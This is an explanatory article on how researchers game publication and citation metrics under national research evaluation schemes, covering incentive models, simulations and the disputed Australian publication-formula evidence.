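# Gaming of publication and citation metrics under national research evaluation

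## National research evaluation: what is counted and what is paid for

In national research evaluation, a government or one of its agencies assesses the research that the country's universities produce. Several countries have set up such systems since the late 1980s, and some have tied funding to the results, an arrangement called performance-based research funding. The government divides research money among universities according to their past results, which may be measured by counting papers or citations, or graded by a panel of experts. Italy has also used paper and citation counts to decide who may become a professor, and Chinese universities have paid authors in cash for individual papers.

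Researchers noticed what counted, and in several of these countries the number of papers or citations rose after the rules came in. People have argued ever since about how much of the rise the rules caused, and how much of that part reflected worthwhile research.

### How a paper becomes a number

Most counts start in a commercial database. Web of Science grew out of the Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield introduced in 1964. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (Karandikar, 2026) reports that the business that included Web of Science was sold in 2016 for 3.55 billion dollars. Its rival, Scopus, belongs to the publisher Elsevier. Each database covers selected journals and records every article's authors, their institutions and countries, and the earlier papers it cites. Each entry in a reference list counts as one citation.

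A database omits articles in journals it does not list, and this excludes far more work in some fields than in others. Norway's national publication committee, Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget, put Scopus's coverage at 95.5 per cent for rheumatology and 16.4 per cent for Nordic studies in *Referat fra møte 12. september 2025* (2025).

The publication count is the number of papers credited to a person, university or country. If a paper has authors in three countries, whole counting gives each country one paper and fractional counting gives each a third. Some governments give more weight to books or to articles in prestigious journals.

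Citation counts need more care because fields cite at very different rates. Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so small changes move their figures a lot. Karandikar recounts that Clarivate, which now owns Web of Science, dropped mathematics from its 2023 list of highly cited researchers for this reason, and said that citation manipulation was part of its concern. The usual remedy is field normalisation, which divides a paper's citations by the world average for papers of the same field and year. A biology paper with 12 citations where the average is 6 scores 2.0, and so does a mathematics paper with 4 where the average is 2.

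For a whole country the simplest version ignores fields. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, give it as

$$RCI_c = \frac{C_c}{P_c} \times \frac{P_w}{C_w}$$

where $C$ stands for citations, $P$ for publications, $c$ for the country and $w$ for the world. A value of 1 means that the country's average paper attracts as many citations as the world's average paper. Suppose a country has 10,000 papers with 60,000 citations, and the world average is 5 per paper. Its citation impact is 1.2. Now its researchers add 5,000 papers that attract 2 citations each. The publication count has gone up by half and total citations have risen too, yet citation impact has dropped to about 0.93. Nobody's earlier work got worse. A fall in citation impact can come entirely from additions at the bottom, and this matters a good deal for reading the Australian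 data.

A researcher's h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of their papers have at least $h$ citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. One more citation to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth would raise it to 5. The researcher can supply all three by writing two new papers that cite the fifth, one of which also cites the fourth.

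A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to everything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A few heavily cited papers can raise the average considerably, so readers can infer little from it about any particular article. This is the core complaint in the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2012 meeting of cell biologists and asked funders and universities to stop using the impact factor in hiring, promotion and funding.

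### Where the reward lands

When a government ties the reward to a university's budget, individual researchers feel it only if the university passes it on. In Australia, an early example, part of each university's operating grant, the "research quantum", had depended since 1995 on a composite index of research income and numbers of publications, according to the University of Queensland's *UQ now second biggest research university Australia* (1998). The publication component was small. Shortly before it was removed, the Australian Department of Education and Training told senators that publications determined 7.4 per cent of total funding. Another official answer to the Parliament of Australia referred to a 10 per cent weighting in the formulae and reported university representatives' view that promotions and global rankings gave academics a stronger reason to publish than the formula did.

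If careers and rankings were a stronger force than the formula, the formula may have had little to do with a surge in papers after 1995. But universities write their own promotion rules, and a university that wants formula money has reason to use those rules to get staff to publish more.

Norway built its budget rule on a weighted count of publications. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Norway*, the system dates from 2004 and awards points based on the type of publication, the number of authors and which of two levels the journal belongs to. The upper level holds the channels that scholars in a field regard as leading, and it should cover about a fifth of the field's output. Other Scandinavian countries adapted the model. In the United Kingdom, panels grade the research that universities submit to the Research Excellence Framework, and the English funding body uses the grades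 to allocate money, weighting each department's research volume for quality.

Italy introduced rewards for institutions and for individual researchers at nearly the same time. The national evaluation (VQR) grades institutions, and its results guide the distribution of the merit-based share of the state's university fund, according to IMT Lucca's *Evaluation of Research Quality*. Celletti (2026), a board member of ANVUR, the agency in charge, stresses in the slides *The Italian research evaluation and the international context* that the VQR does not concern individual researchers. They are assessed separately through the National Scientific Habilitation, which they need before they can apply for a professorship. Candidates in the sciences must pass thresholds on two of three figures: number of articles, number of citations and h-index. Self-citations count. Baccini and colleagues describe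 Italian career steps in these fields as "entirely regulated" by bibliometric rules, which slightly overstates the case, since a committee of five still decides among those who pass the thresholds. The first VQR began in 2011 and the first habilitation round in 2012, so timing alone cannot show which of them caused any change in behaviour.

Third, metrics can determine payments made directly to researchers. Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in journals listed in the Science Citation Index, often on a scale that rose with the journal's impact factor.

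| Country | Reward goes to | Measure | From | Position in late 2026, or latest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | University budget | Publication count, inside a formula with research income | 1995 | Ended 2016; the current formulas contain no publication count |
| Australia (ERA) | University budget in 2012 and 2015; reputation | Panel ratings, based mainly on citation data in the sciences | 2010 | Discontinued 2023 |
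| United Kingdom | University budget | Panel grades for submitted research | 1986 | In force; England's 2026–27 grants use the 2021 results |
| Norway | University budget | Publication points, two journal levels | 2004 | Ended for universities in 2025; kept for hospitals and research institutes |
| Denmark | University budget | Publication points, adapted from Norway | About 2010 | Ended around the close of 2021 |
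| Finland | University budget | Publications weighted by journal level | 2015 | Journal levels still maintained in 2025 |
| Italy (VQR) | University budget | Grades, drawn largely from citation data in the first two rounds | 2011 | In force; 2020–2024 results presented May 2026 |
| Italy (habilitation) | Individual career | Articles, citations, h-index (sciences) | 2012 | In use in 2019 |
| China | Individual pocket | Papers in indexed journals, often scaled by impact factor | Early 1990s | Ministries told universities in 2020 to stop paying per paper |

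Official pages give the current rules for four of the seven countries. The Australian Department of Education's *Calculating research block grants* lists only research income and completed research degrees as inputs. The Research Support Program, one of the two grants based on these inputs, has A$1.11 billion to distribute in 2026. The department's *Calculation of Research Support Program allocations* ties 47 per cent of it to competitive grant income and 53 per cent to income from industry and other partners. These rules took effect in January 2017. Sawczak, in *Without a clear sense of purpose, what is the future of national*, interprets the successive Australian formulas as reflecting the government's concerns at the time, with points awarded per publication when it wanted more output and industry income rewarded when it wanted collaboration. Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA),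 a separate exercise that rated disciplines within each university, influenced funding in only two of its four rounds, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Australia*.

In Norway, the directorate for higher education, HK-dir, announced in *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher* (2024) that publication points would no longer count towards university funding from 2025. Universities must still report their publications, so the data should eventually show whether publishing habits change back. Research England (2026) has allocated its formula grants for 2026–27. In Italy, Oldani's *The State of Italian Universities. Anvur Report* covers the presentation of the latest VQR results on 28 May and mentions criticism of the government's changes to ANVUR's governance.

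### Gaming, intended response and fraud

All of these rules are meant to change behaviour, so a change in behaviour is not evidence of abuse. An academic who starts publishing work that would once have gone unpublished, or who sends a strong paper to a more demanding journal, is responding as the ministry hoped. Norway's committee says explicitly that its upper level should guide where researchers try to publish their leading work.

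Gaming means raising a measured score in ways that leave unchanged, or lower, the research value the score should track. Standard examples are splitting one piece of research into several papers to raise the count and forming a citation club, a group of researchers who cite one another to lift their scores. Gaming often breaks no written rule. Fraud involves deception about the work itself or its review, such as invented data, a manuscript bought from a paper mill, or a fake referee. Critics of metrics tend to list all of these together, and Karandikar's summary of a 2020 essay collection goes from splitting to fabricated editorial boards in one sentence. Grouping them makes sense if the aim is to show that one pressure feeds them all, but it is unhelpful for measurement because each leaves different traces and a policy may increase one without affecting another.

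Legitimate citation is hardest to distinguish from gaming when researchers cite themselves. A statistician who published a method in 2015 and applies it in 2020 has to cite the earlier paper, because readers need to know where the method comes from and repeating it in full would waste their time. In Italy that citation also counts towards the habilitation threshold. If she adds references to two more of her own papers, both loosely relevant, because she plans to apply for habilitation the following year, the database records three identical links without her reasons for any of them. She might sincerely defend all three.

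No study can reliably classify single citations as legitimate or gamed. Researchers instead compare rates, asking whether self-citation rises more among people who need the score, or whether a country's inwardness (the percentage of its citations that come from papers with an author in the same country) grows faster than its neighbours'. A rate can show that a group's citation patterns changed, but each person in the group can still plausibly deny gaming the metrics.

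### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Both laws that writers on this subject quote come from outside research evaluation. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, was talking about monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks targeted certain measures of the money supply because they had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern that has held in the past will usually break down when officials start using it for control. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded it into the version most people know, that a measure stops being a good measure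 once it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, the simplest of which is selection on a noisy measure. For example, a university that hires whoever has the highest h-index will hire some people who were lucky in their citations.

In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police forces judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.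 This raised the clearance rate but made sentencing worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Applied to research, Goodhart's claim is that citation counts may stop tracking quality. Campbell's adds that scientists do worse science. Evidence for the first, such as a jump in self-citation, is much easier to collect than evidence for the second.

### Kinds of study

The evidence on what evaluation rules did to researchers comes in several forms, each with its own use.

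- Models of incentives work out which gaming moves would pay under a given rule, whether or not anyone makes them.
- National statistics show the size and timing of a change. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, used them to set a rising share of papers against a falling citation rank.
- Individual records allow a comparison between researchers who needed a higher score and colleagues who did not.
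- Documents, such as bonus schedules and submission files, establish exactly what a university rewarded or put forward.
- Interviews and surveys get at motives, though people under-report their own gaming.
- Cross-country regressions test whether a pattern holds beyond one national case, at the price of crude measures of policy.
- Experiments with AI systems trained on citation data let the experimenter switch the reward on and off, which nobody can do to a country, but the subject is a program and not a professor.

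## What models of incentives predict

Economists had a theory of paying for measurable output before most of the national rules existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage even where the employer could easily measure output. They argued that most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part changes how the worker divides time among all of them. Americans were then debating whether to tie teachers' pay to pupils' test scores, and opponents feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and writing to drill tested material.

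### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose a researcher divides her effort between producing papers, $e_1$, and taking care, $e_2$, which includes checking results and staying with a hard question. Her university pays her $\alpha_1$ per unit of measured quantity and $\alpha_2$ per unit of measured quality. In the simplest version, the cost of work to her, $C$, depends only on her total effort. She will then do some of both only if

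$$\alpha_1 = C'(e_1 + e_2) = \alpha_2$$

where $C'$ is the cost to her of a little more effort. If $\alpha_1$ is the larger, she earns more by moving her effort into papers, and care gets none. When the university cannot measure quality at all, $\alpha_2$ is zero, so any bonus for papers has this effect.

A bonus for papers draws all effort away from careful work if the two tasks compete fully for the same hours. If they compete only partly, the bonus draws away some of the care. If writing papers makes careful work easier, the bonus increases both. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer does best to pay no bonus when the unmeasured part of a job is essential. The proof depends on people being willing to work up to a point without a bonus, which seems true of most academics.

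In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) concludes that an employer can encourage quality indirectly by paying less for quantity, and that the accuracy of a measure is not a sufficient reason to pay for it. The second point applies to publication counts, which a ministry can take from a database with little error. Holmstrom adds that much the same distortions appear when workers seek promotion rather than a bonus, so the theory covers Italy's habilitation thresholds as well as China's cash payments.

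The lecture also covers manipulation, where the worker can raise the score through an activity with no value to the employer. If real work and manipulation are equally easy, and effort $e$ on either costs the researcher $e^2/2$, a bonus of $\alpha$ per point leads her to put $\alpha$ into each. The employer gets $\alpha$ of real value and the total cost of effort is $\alpha^2$, so the net gain is greatest at $\alpha = 1/2$. At $\alpha = 1$, which would be the right bonus if nobody could manipulate the score, the cost equals the value and the net gain is zero. A rule can therefore be sensible even if it leads to some gaming, provided the reward is weak enough.

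There is some direct evidence of the shift in effort. De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, used a natural experiment and found that professors moved effort from teaching to research when research incentives became stronger. Klein (2013), in *Field Experiment in Multitasking*, describes similar results from an experiment in Chinese factories, where workers favoured tasks with measurable output. Neither measured whether research became more careless.

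### Weak methods without cheating

The multitask model assumes that people respond to the reward, but *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that research can get worse even if nobody does so. The paper simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat and never adjust their methods to publish more. Each has a power, which is the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and a level of effort between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives (false hypotheses reported as true) but slows the lab down. One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

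In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes after each round of studies. A new lab replaces it and copies, with small random changes, the methods of the lab with the most credit for publications among another random ten. The copying represents successful professors training the next generation. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times for each setting, with a million steps per run.

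With power fixed at 0.8, effort fell from its starting value of 75 towards the minimum. Their formulas give the following for one lab over 100 steps:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the careful lab. It also publishes more true findings, because in this model effort does not help a lab detect them. But a reader cannot tell its 8 true findings from its 60 false ones.

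Smaldino and McElreath then tested replication as a remedy. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of the original paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Because the model had many labs, some careless ones escaped detection, and these had the most papers.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from the written description and got the same main result. They also found a coding error that made the original program ignore each lab's own evolved rate of replication. With the error corrected, labs in the model turn almost entirely to replication for a while, because journals always accept it, then abandon it once careless new work is better rewarded.

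According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, the mechanism needs only a bottleneck in hiring and a link between getting through it and metrics that people can exploit. Researchers who do plan their careers may produce similar results. In an optimisation model quoted in *Reproducibility of science*, they do best by running small studies with only 10 to 40 per cent statistical power, and half of what they publish is wrong. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) finds a comparable collapse of effort when reviewers can check only a few claims.

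But the result depends on what labs gain from effort. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) lets labs also use effort to choose better hypotheses. In one simulation, a lab at minimum effort picks a true hypothesis 1 per cent of the time, and this rises towards 25 per cent as effort increases. Effort rose in this simulation, and false positives stayed near the lowest rate that the field's techniques allow. A lab that reduces its effort picks worse hypotheses, so its tests reject more of them and it has less to publish. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab the better hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before.

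In the simulations, bad science can win at any setting, and where a field ends up depends partly on where it starts. Pressure to publish could therefore damage one discipline and leave another unharmed. Neither simulation includes a ministry or a funding formula. Labs in both compete for publications from the beginning, so a national rule would at most add to that pressure.

### Six gaming moves

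Six ways of gaming the metrics leave traces in databases or in the files that universities submit for evaluation, but databases don't record how carefully a lab worked.

| Move | What people do | What it raises | Trace in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divide one piece of research into several papers | Publication count; sometimes the h-index | More and shorter papers per author, with overlapping data, text and references |
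| Moving to easier journals | Send work to indexed journals that reject little | Publication count | A growing share of papers in journals with low citation rates or quick acceptance |
| Citation exchange | Cite their own papers, or form a citation club | Citation count, h-index, citation impact | Rising self-citation; pairs or groups who cite each other far more than their field does |
| Arranging credit | Add authors who did little, or add an affiliation | Counts for each added person or institution | Longer author lists and more authors with several affiliations, without larger projects |
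| Selecting and timing | Submit only the best work or staff, and hire or publish just before a deadline | Average grade or citation impact | A gap between what a university produced and what it submitted; bunching before the deadline |
| Following fast topics | Choose subjects because papers on them collect citations quickly | Early citation counts | Authors moving to heavily cited topics, away from slow ones |

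Every trace in the table also has an innocent explanation. Author lists grow as experiments grow, and some evaluation rules require universities to select their best work. Changes of topic are the hardest to interpret, since a virologist who turned to coronaviruses in 2020 collected citations quickly but also had good reasons for the move apart from citations.

How researchers can raise their scores depends on how the metric is calculated. A paper with 20 citations gives its author an h-index of 1. If she splits it into four papers with 5 citations each, her h-index rises to 4, but her average falls from 20 to 5. A rule based on averages discourages splitting and encourages researchers to publish only the papers they expect to be cited well. Ismailov (2025), in *Metrics Over Merit*, an openly satirical opinion paper, compares a researcher who has three papers cited at twice the world average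 and seven at a tenth of it with a co-author who wrote only the three good ones. The first averages 0.67 and the second 2. Ismailov is criticizing a scoring system in Azerbaijan where an article in a leading mathematics journal can lower its author's total until somebody cites it. He predicts that researchers will respond by avoiding subjects where citations come slowly, citing themselves and even planting small errors so that they can publish a correction that cites the original.

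### What splitting pays

Suppose a project takes 80 hours of research, and each paper takes 10 hours to write and earns 1 point. A researcher who reports each project in one paper earns 1 point for 90 hours of work. If she spreads the same findings over four papers, she earns 4 points for 120 hours, which triples her points per hour. Over 1,440 working hours she scores 48 points instead of 16, but she discovers less because she completes 12 projects instead of 16.

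A quality weight can cancel the advantage of splitting a paper. If the complete paper gets into a better journal and earns 3 points while each fragment earns 1, the complete paper's 3 points for 90 hours is the same rate as four fragments' 4 points for 120 hours. Norway's system uses this idea in its two journal levels. But eight fragments would earn 8 points for 160 hours, which is a higher rate. With these hours, the weight must be at least 9 to remove the advantage of splitting into any number of fragments. If the fragments also get into the better journal, the weight makes no difference.

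If a cap limits the count to four papers a year, the splitter can reach it with one project in 120 hours, while a colleague who writes complete papers needs four projects and 360 hours. Both have time to reach the cap, so splitting no longer produces a higher score, but it is still the fastest way to get the maximum. Combining the cap with the quality weight discourages splitting more, because four complete papers then score 12 and four fragments score 4.

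Under whole counting, two researchers who add each other's names to their papers both double their score for no extra work. Fractional counting removes this gain by giving each of them half a point per paper. It does not remove the gain from splitting a paper into fragments, because credit is halved for the complete paper and the fragments alike, so splitting still triples the rate at which they earn points.

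The tripling comes entirely from the hours chosen for the example. If the research takes 10 hours and each paper takes 80 to write, splitting the work into four papers takes 330 hours and earns 4 points, only 9 per cent more points per hour than writing one paper. None of the models in this section can predict the size of an effect in a real country, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured there, such as how much weight a promotion committee gives to one more paper. Smaldino and McElreath call their own simulation illustrative and did not test systematically how the results change with the settings.

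### Predictions that records can test

The models can predict the direction and pattern of gaming. If a rule causes gaming, behaviour should change most among people whose reward depends on the rule, such as Italian scientists who still need the habilitation. The type of gaming should fit the measure, with researchers splitting results into more papers and choosing easier journals under a plain publication count, and citing themselves more under the h-index. Splitting should also be more common where data are expensive to collect and papers are quick to write.

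The multitask model and the Smaldino and McElreath simulation make different predictions about timing. In the multitask model, people respond directly to a reward, so their behavior can change within a year or two and change back when the reward ends. In the simulation, methods spread through hiring, so they should take hold slowly and outlast the rule, because universities still employ the people they hired under it. Australia and Norway have both ended their payments for publications, so these predictions could be tested there.

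The rival prediction is that paying for output produces more good research. Some theory supports this. In a model with one task, a stronger incentive leads to more work, and Stewart and Plotkin show that competition for publications can sustain careful methods. A rule can also change who does the research. De Philippis found that professors with lower research ability left when the requirements tightened, which could raise output per head even if those who stayed worked no differently.

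Paying for output should increase the number of papers whether researchers respond by gaming the metrics or by doing more good research. Average citation impact could fall in either case, because extra papers that are sound but ordinary also lower the average. The number of highly cited papers, excluding self-citations, is a better test. If the payments lead to more good research, that number should rise along with the total number of papers, and self-citation should rise no faster among researchers close to a threshold than among other researchers.

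## Australia: publication statistics before and after a funding formula

From 1995 the Australian government paid universities for each publication, at the same rate for a routine article as for one reporting a major discovery. This resembles the bonus for papers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Linda Butler, who analysed publication data at the Australian National University, reported in 2003 that output had risen and citation impact had fallen. Critics of payment by publication count have cited the case ever since. In 2017 three other researchers re-examined the case with longer data series and concluded that quality had risen.

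### What the formula paid

The government funded university research through two research councils, which gave grants to individual projects after peer review, and through the education department, which set aside roughly 5 per cent of the universities' block operating grants for research and research training. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, describes how the department divided that money. From the start of the 1990s it used a formula that counted only outside research income. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and in 1995 the department added publications and research students to the formula. It divided the 1996 money according to work published in 1993 and 1994, so some papers earned money even though they came out before the formula included publications.

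Publications had a weight of 12.5 per cent in the research quantum in 1996 and 10 per cent in 2000. Since the quantum made up only about 5 per cent of the operating grant, the publication count determined about 0.6 per cent of the grant. But it was easy to work out how much money one more article would bring in, and the figures soon became common knowledge in universities.

| Funding year | A$ per unit | Weighted publications | Money tied to publications (A$ million) |
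|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 761 | 42,259 | 32.1 |
| 2000 | 1,089 | 24,390 | 26.6 |
| 2002 | 3,307 | 26,877 | 88.9 |

These totals include money from postgraduate award schemes, which used similar formulas. The 1996 price was low partly because the department had accepted 22 types of publication for 1994. After auditing a sample, it cut the list to four: books (counted as five units each), book chapters, refereed articles and refereed conference papers. The price tripled after 2001 because the government distributed more of its existing research money by formula.

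The government fixed the total funding in advance. If every university published 10 per cent more papers, the payment per paper would fall and none would gain, but any university that did not publish more while the others did would lose money.

*Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior by the subjects* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, 2018) cites a later finding by Woelert and McKenzie that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the main national indicators into their internal rules and changed only details. Researchers also had to consider the separate standards of grant committees, promotion committees and colleagues in their discipline, some of which conflicted,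 according to Butler.

The audit rules gave universities a reason to favour indexed journals, because they had to prove that a journal used peer review unless it was in the main citation indexes. Some of the later rise in indexed papers may therefore come from articles that authors would once have sent to local journals. The department's own weighted count of publications would be the natural check, and it rose by 10 per cent between the 2000 and 2002 allocations. It can't be used to test this for the early 1990s, because the department kept changing which publications it accepted.

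### Butler's evidence

Butler found that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index had grown by 25 per cent in a decade, although people had expected pressures on universities to cause a decline. The country's citation impact fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. She considered whether her methods or the universities' circumstances could explain these changes, and compared two universities that had adopted different research management strategies in the late 1980s. She concluded that the driving force appeared to be the "increased culture of evaluation" in universities, with money for publication counts as a large part of it.

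Butler's other 2003 article showed that the biggest increase had come in journals at the lower end of the impact scale. Her 2004 chapter extends that work. She sorted the indexed journals into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles, for each five-year window from 1981–85 to 1996–2000, and calculated the share of each group's papers that came from Australian universities.

| Journals, by citation rate | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
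|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Growth was faster in every group after universities began reporting their publications, and by far the fastest in the bottom group. Hiring doesn't seem to explain this, since staff numbers grew no faster than before. Reforms in 1988 had turned colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but Butler found that these new universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, though that is still a sizeable part.

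Her best evidence that university policy caused the rise comes from researchers outside the universities. The national science agency CSIRO, the hospitals and the government's research agencies had no publication formula, and none shows a turning point around 1989–93. CSIRO's share of world papers fell while its number of papers held steady, and the hospitals' share of the top journals climbed at much the same pace throughout. This makes it unlikely that the rise came from something that affected all Australian science, such as the database adding Australian journals. But it doesn't show that the formula was the cause, because anything else that happened only to universities in those years, including the 1988 reforms, would produce the same contrast.

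The rise also appeared in every field. In most fields the bottom group grew most, by 137 per cent in chemistry and 77 per cent in mathematics. Physics was a partial exception, with a 42 per cent gain in the top journals. Butler took the spread across fields as support for her explanation because the formula applied to all of them, but the reforms applied to all of them too. She also cited Spain, which began paying individual researchers bonuses in 1989 for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and where output then rose well above its earlier trend. The Spanish result makes it more plausible that researchers respond to money for papers, but it is weak evidence that a small payment to an Australian university was enough to have that effect.

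Universities behaved quite differently under the same formula, so local decisions must have mattered a good deal. Of the 28 universities with at least 100 papers in 1988–92, 24 increased their output faster in the second period, and 15 of those grew most in the bottom group of journals. The University of Adelaide's share of the bottom journals tripled, while its share of the top ones rose by 23 per cent. James Cook University's output grew most in the top journals.

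In 1999 one university received over 40 per cent of its research quantum through publications and five others received over 20 per cent, while the older research universities were mostly at or below 10 per cent. This variation might have allowed a stronger test of whether the money caused the rise in publications. If it did, output should have grown fastest at the universities that depended on that money most. Output did grow fastest at the former colleges and institutes of technology, but they were also acquiring qualified research staff for the first time, so it would have grown rapidly under any formula.

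### Did quality fall?

Australian universities also gained ground in the best journals, which counts against the claim that their research got worse. When Butler released the figures, some people called them good news for that reason, and Butler conceded that they might be right about the top journals. She objected that the government had meant the formula to reward quality, which publication counts don't measure. Her criticism of the formula is fair, but it doesn't settle whether research suffered.

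The same growth rates can suggest either improvement or decline, depending on the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Australian authors had 100 papers, with 40 in the top group of journals and 30, 20 and 10 in the others, and that papers in the four groups received 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations on average. At Butler's growth rates, the 100 papers become about 137. Total citations rise by 28 per cent and average citations per paper fall by 6 per cent, though nobody's work has got worse. Whether a 6 per cent fall would lower a country's place in a ranking depends on how close together the countries are.

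A country can also drop a place in a ranking with no change in its own citations if another country improves. Denmark, for example, reversed its 1980s decline and then improved for two decades relative to other developed countries, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019).

### The fall in rank came before the money

Australia dropped from sixth to tenth between 1988 and 1993. Universities first reported their publications in 1993, and the department first paid for them in the mid-1990s. Authors had probably written many of the papers that appeared in 1993 a year or more earlier. So the payments cannot have caused the drop unless researchers changed their habits before the payments began.

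The early fall may have other causes. The 1988 reforms brought in institutions with little research experience, and their first papers may well have attracted few citations. Butler's table also shows some drift towards weaker journals before the formula existed. Between 1981–85 and 1988–92, the universities' share of the third group rose by 22 per cent while their shares of the top two groups slipped.

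The formula could have caused what happened after 1993, including the widening gap below ninth place and most of the jump in the bottom journals. But the timing is a little odd, because the jump came when a paper earned a university roughly A$1,000 or less, and that amount tripled only after 2001. If universities were publishing more for the money, their output should have grown even faster after that, but Butler's series ends in 2000 and can't be used to check.

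Researchers also disagree about when the policy began. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) says Australia linked publication counts to funding in 1993, when the reporting started. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) places the change in the mid-1990s. If the policy began in 1990, most of the fall in rank came after it, but if it began in 1995, all of the fall came before it.

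### The 2017 dispute

In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) challenged Butler's analysis after repeating and extending it. They concluded that Australia had increased both its share of papers and the quality of its research after the policy began, so its total impact had grown greatly. They also reconstructed Butler's data and reported that a decline was hard to find even there.

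| | Butler | van den Besselaar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Citation indexes as they stood around 2000, with standardised addresses | Data available in 2017, plus a reconstruction of Butler's |
| Period | 1988–93 for the fall in rank; 1981–2000 for journals | Longer series |
| Measure | Rank among 11 countries; citation level of the journals | Average impact per paper; total impact |
| Start of policy | Reporting in 1993, with reactions before that | Early 1990s |
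| Conclusion | Output up, impact down | Output up, impact up |

The choice between average and total impact explains only part of the disagreement, because Abramo and colleagues report that the 2017 analysis also found a rise in the average. The data may explain more. National trends can be sensitive to how a database is put together, as an earlier dispute over British science showed. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff argues that the supposed British decline was an artefact of two choices. Analysts had used a fixed set of journals, which missed new areas of research, and fractional counting, which reduced Britain's score whenever its scientists worked with foreigners. Although his argument concerns Britain, it is a reason to take the failed reconstruction seriously. If the Australian decline can't be found in Butler's own period, its timing relative to the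 formula hardly matters. However, difficulty in finding the decline does not establish that there was none.

A longer series gives a policy more time to take effect, but it also includes more of the other changes that could affect citations. The Australian government had rebuilt its formulas by 2002 and ran ERA from 2010, so a rise in citation impact over such a period might owe something to any of these policies, or to none. New Zealand, which did not have Australia's formula, went from 1.12 times the expected number of citations in 2006–10 to 1.34 times in 2016–20, according to Figure.NZ's *Academic impact of research for Australian and New Zealand universities*. Australia's figure was 1.18 times the expected number in 2006–10, a decade after the payments began. That is hard to reconcile with lasting damage, but it can't show what Australia's score would have been without the formula.

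Van den Besselaar and colleagues also argued that if output-based funding affects research quality at all, the effect is positive. This claim is weaker because it attributes a rising trend to the policy, and they criticise Butler for making the same kind of inference. Their results are evidence against the claim that the formula caused a large and lasting fall in quality, but they cannot show whether Australian research would have improved more without it.

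The *Journal of Informetrics* printed the article together with comments from Butler and others. Butler denied that her conclusions were premature. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* summarises her argument that universities knew the policy was coming and had begun to respond well before the government formally introduced it. She also rejected the inference that papers in low-impact journals are of low quality, and repeated that output in high-impact journals had grown, though more slowly.

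Early reactions are plausible, since a vice-chancellor who expects the government to count papers in two years' time has reason to encourage publication now. But if universities could respond before the policy began, there is no clear "before" period, and almost any change in the years around 1990 could count as evidence for Butler's argument. Records of what universities told their staff between 1988 and 1993 would help a great deal. Her comparison of two universities provides some evidence, but two institutions can't show much about a whole country. Her second reply also narrows the disagreement, because if a paper in a low-impact journal needn't be a poor paper, then growth in publication in those journals is not by itself evidence that research got worse.

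In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions and asked what could explain the disagreement. Gläser, Hicks, and Aagaard with Schneider also commented, and van den Besselaar and his co-authors replied. According to Abramo and colleagues, the exchange grew from the Australian case into a wider debate about how to study performance-based research funding. They argue that a formula based on total citations would have given nobody a reason to produce low-value papers. That may be true of papers nobody cites, but such a formula would also reward citation clubs.

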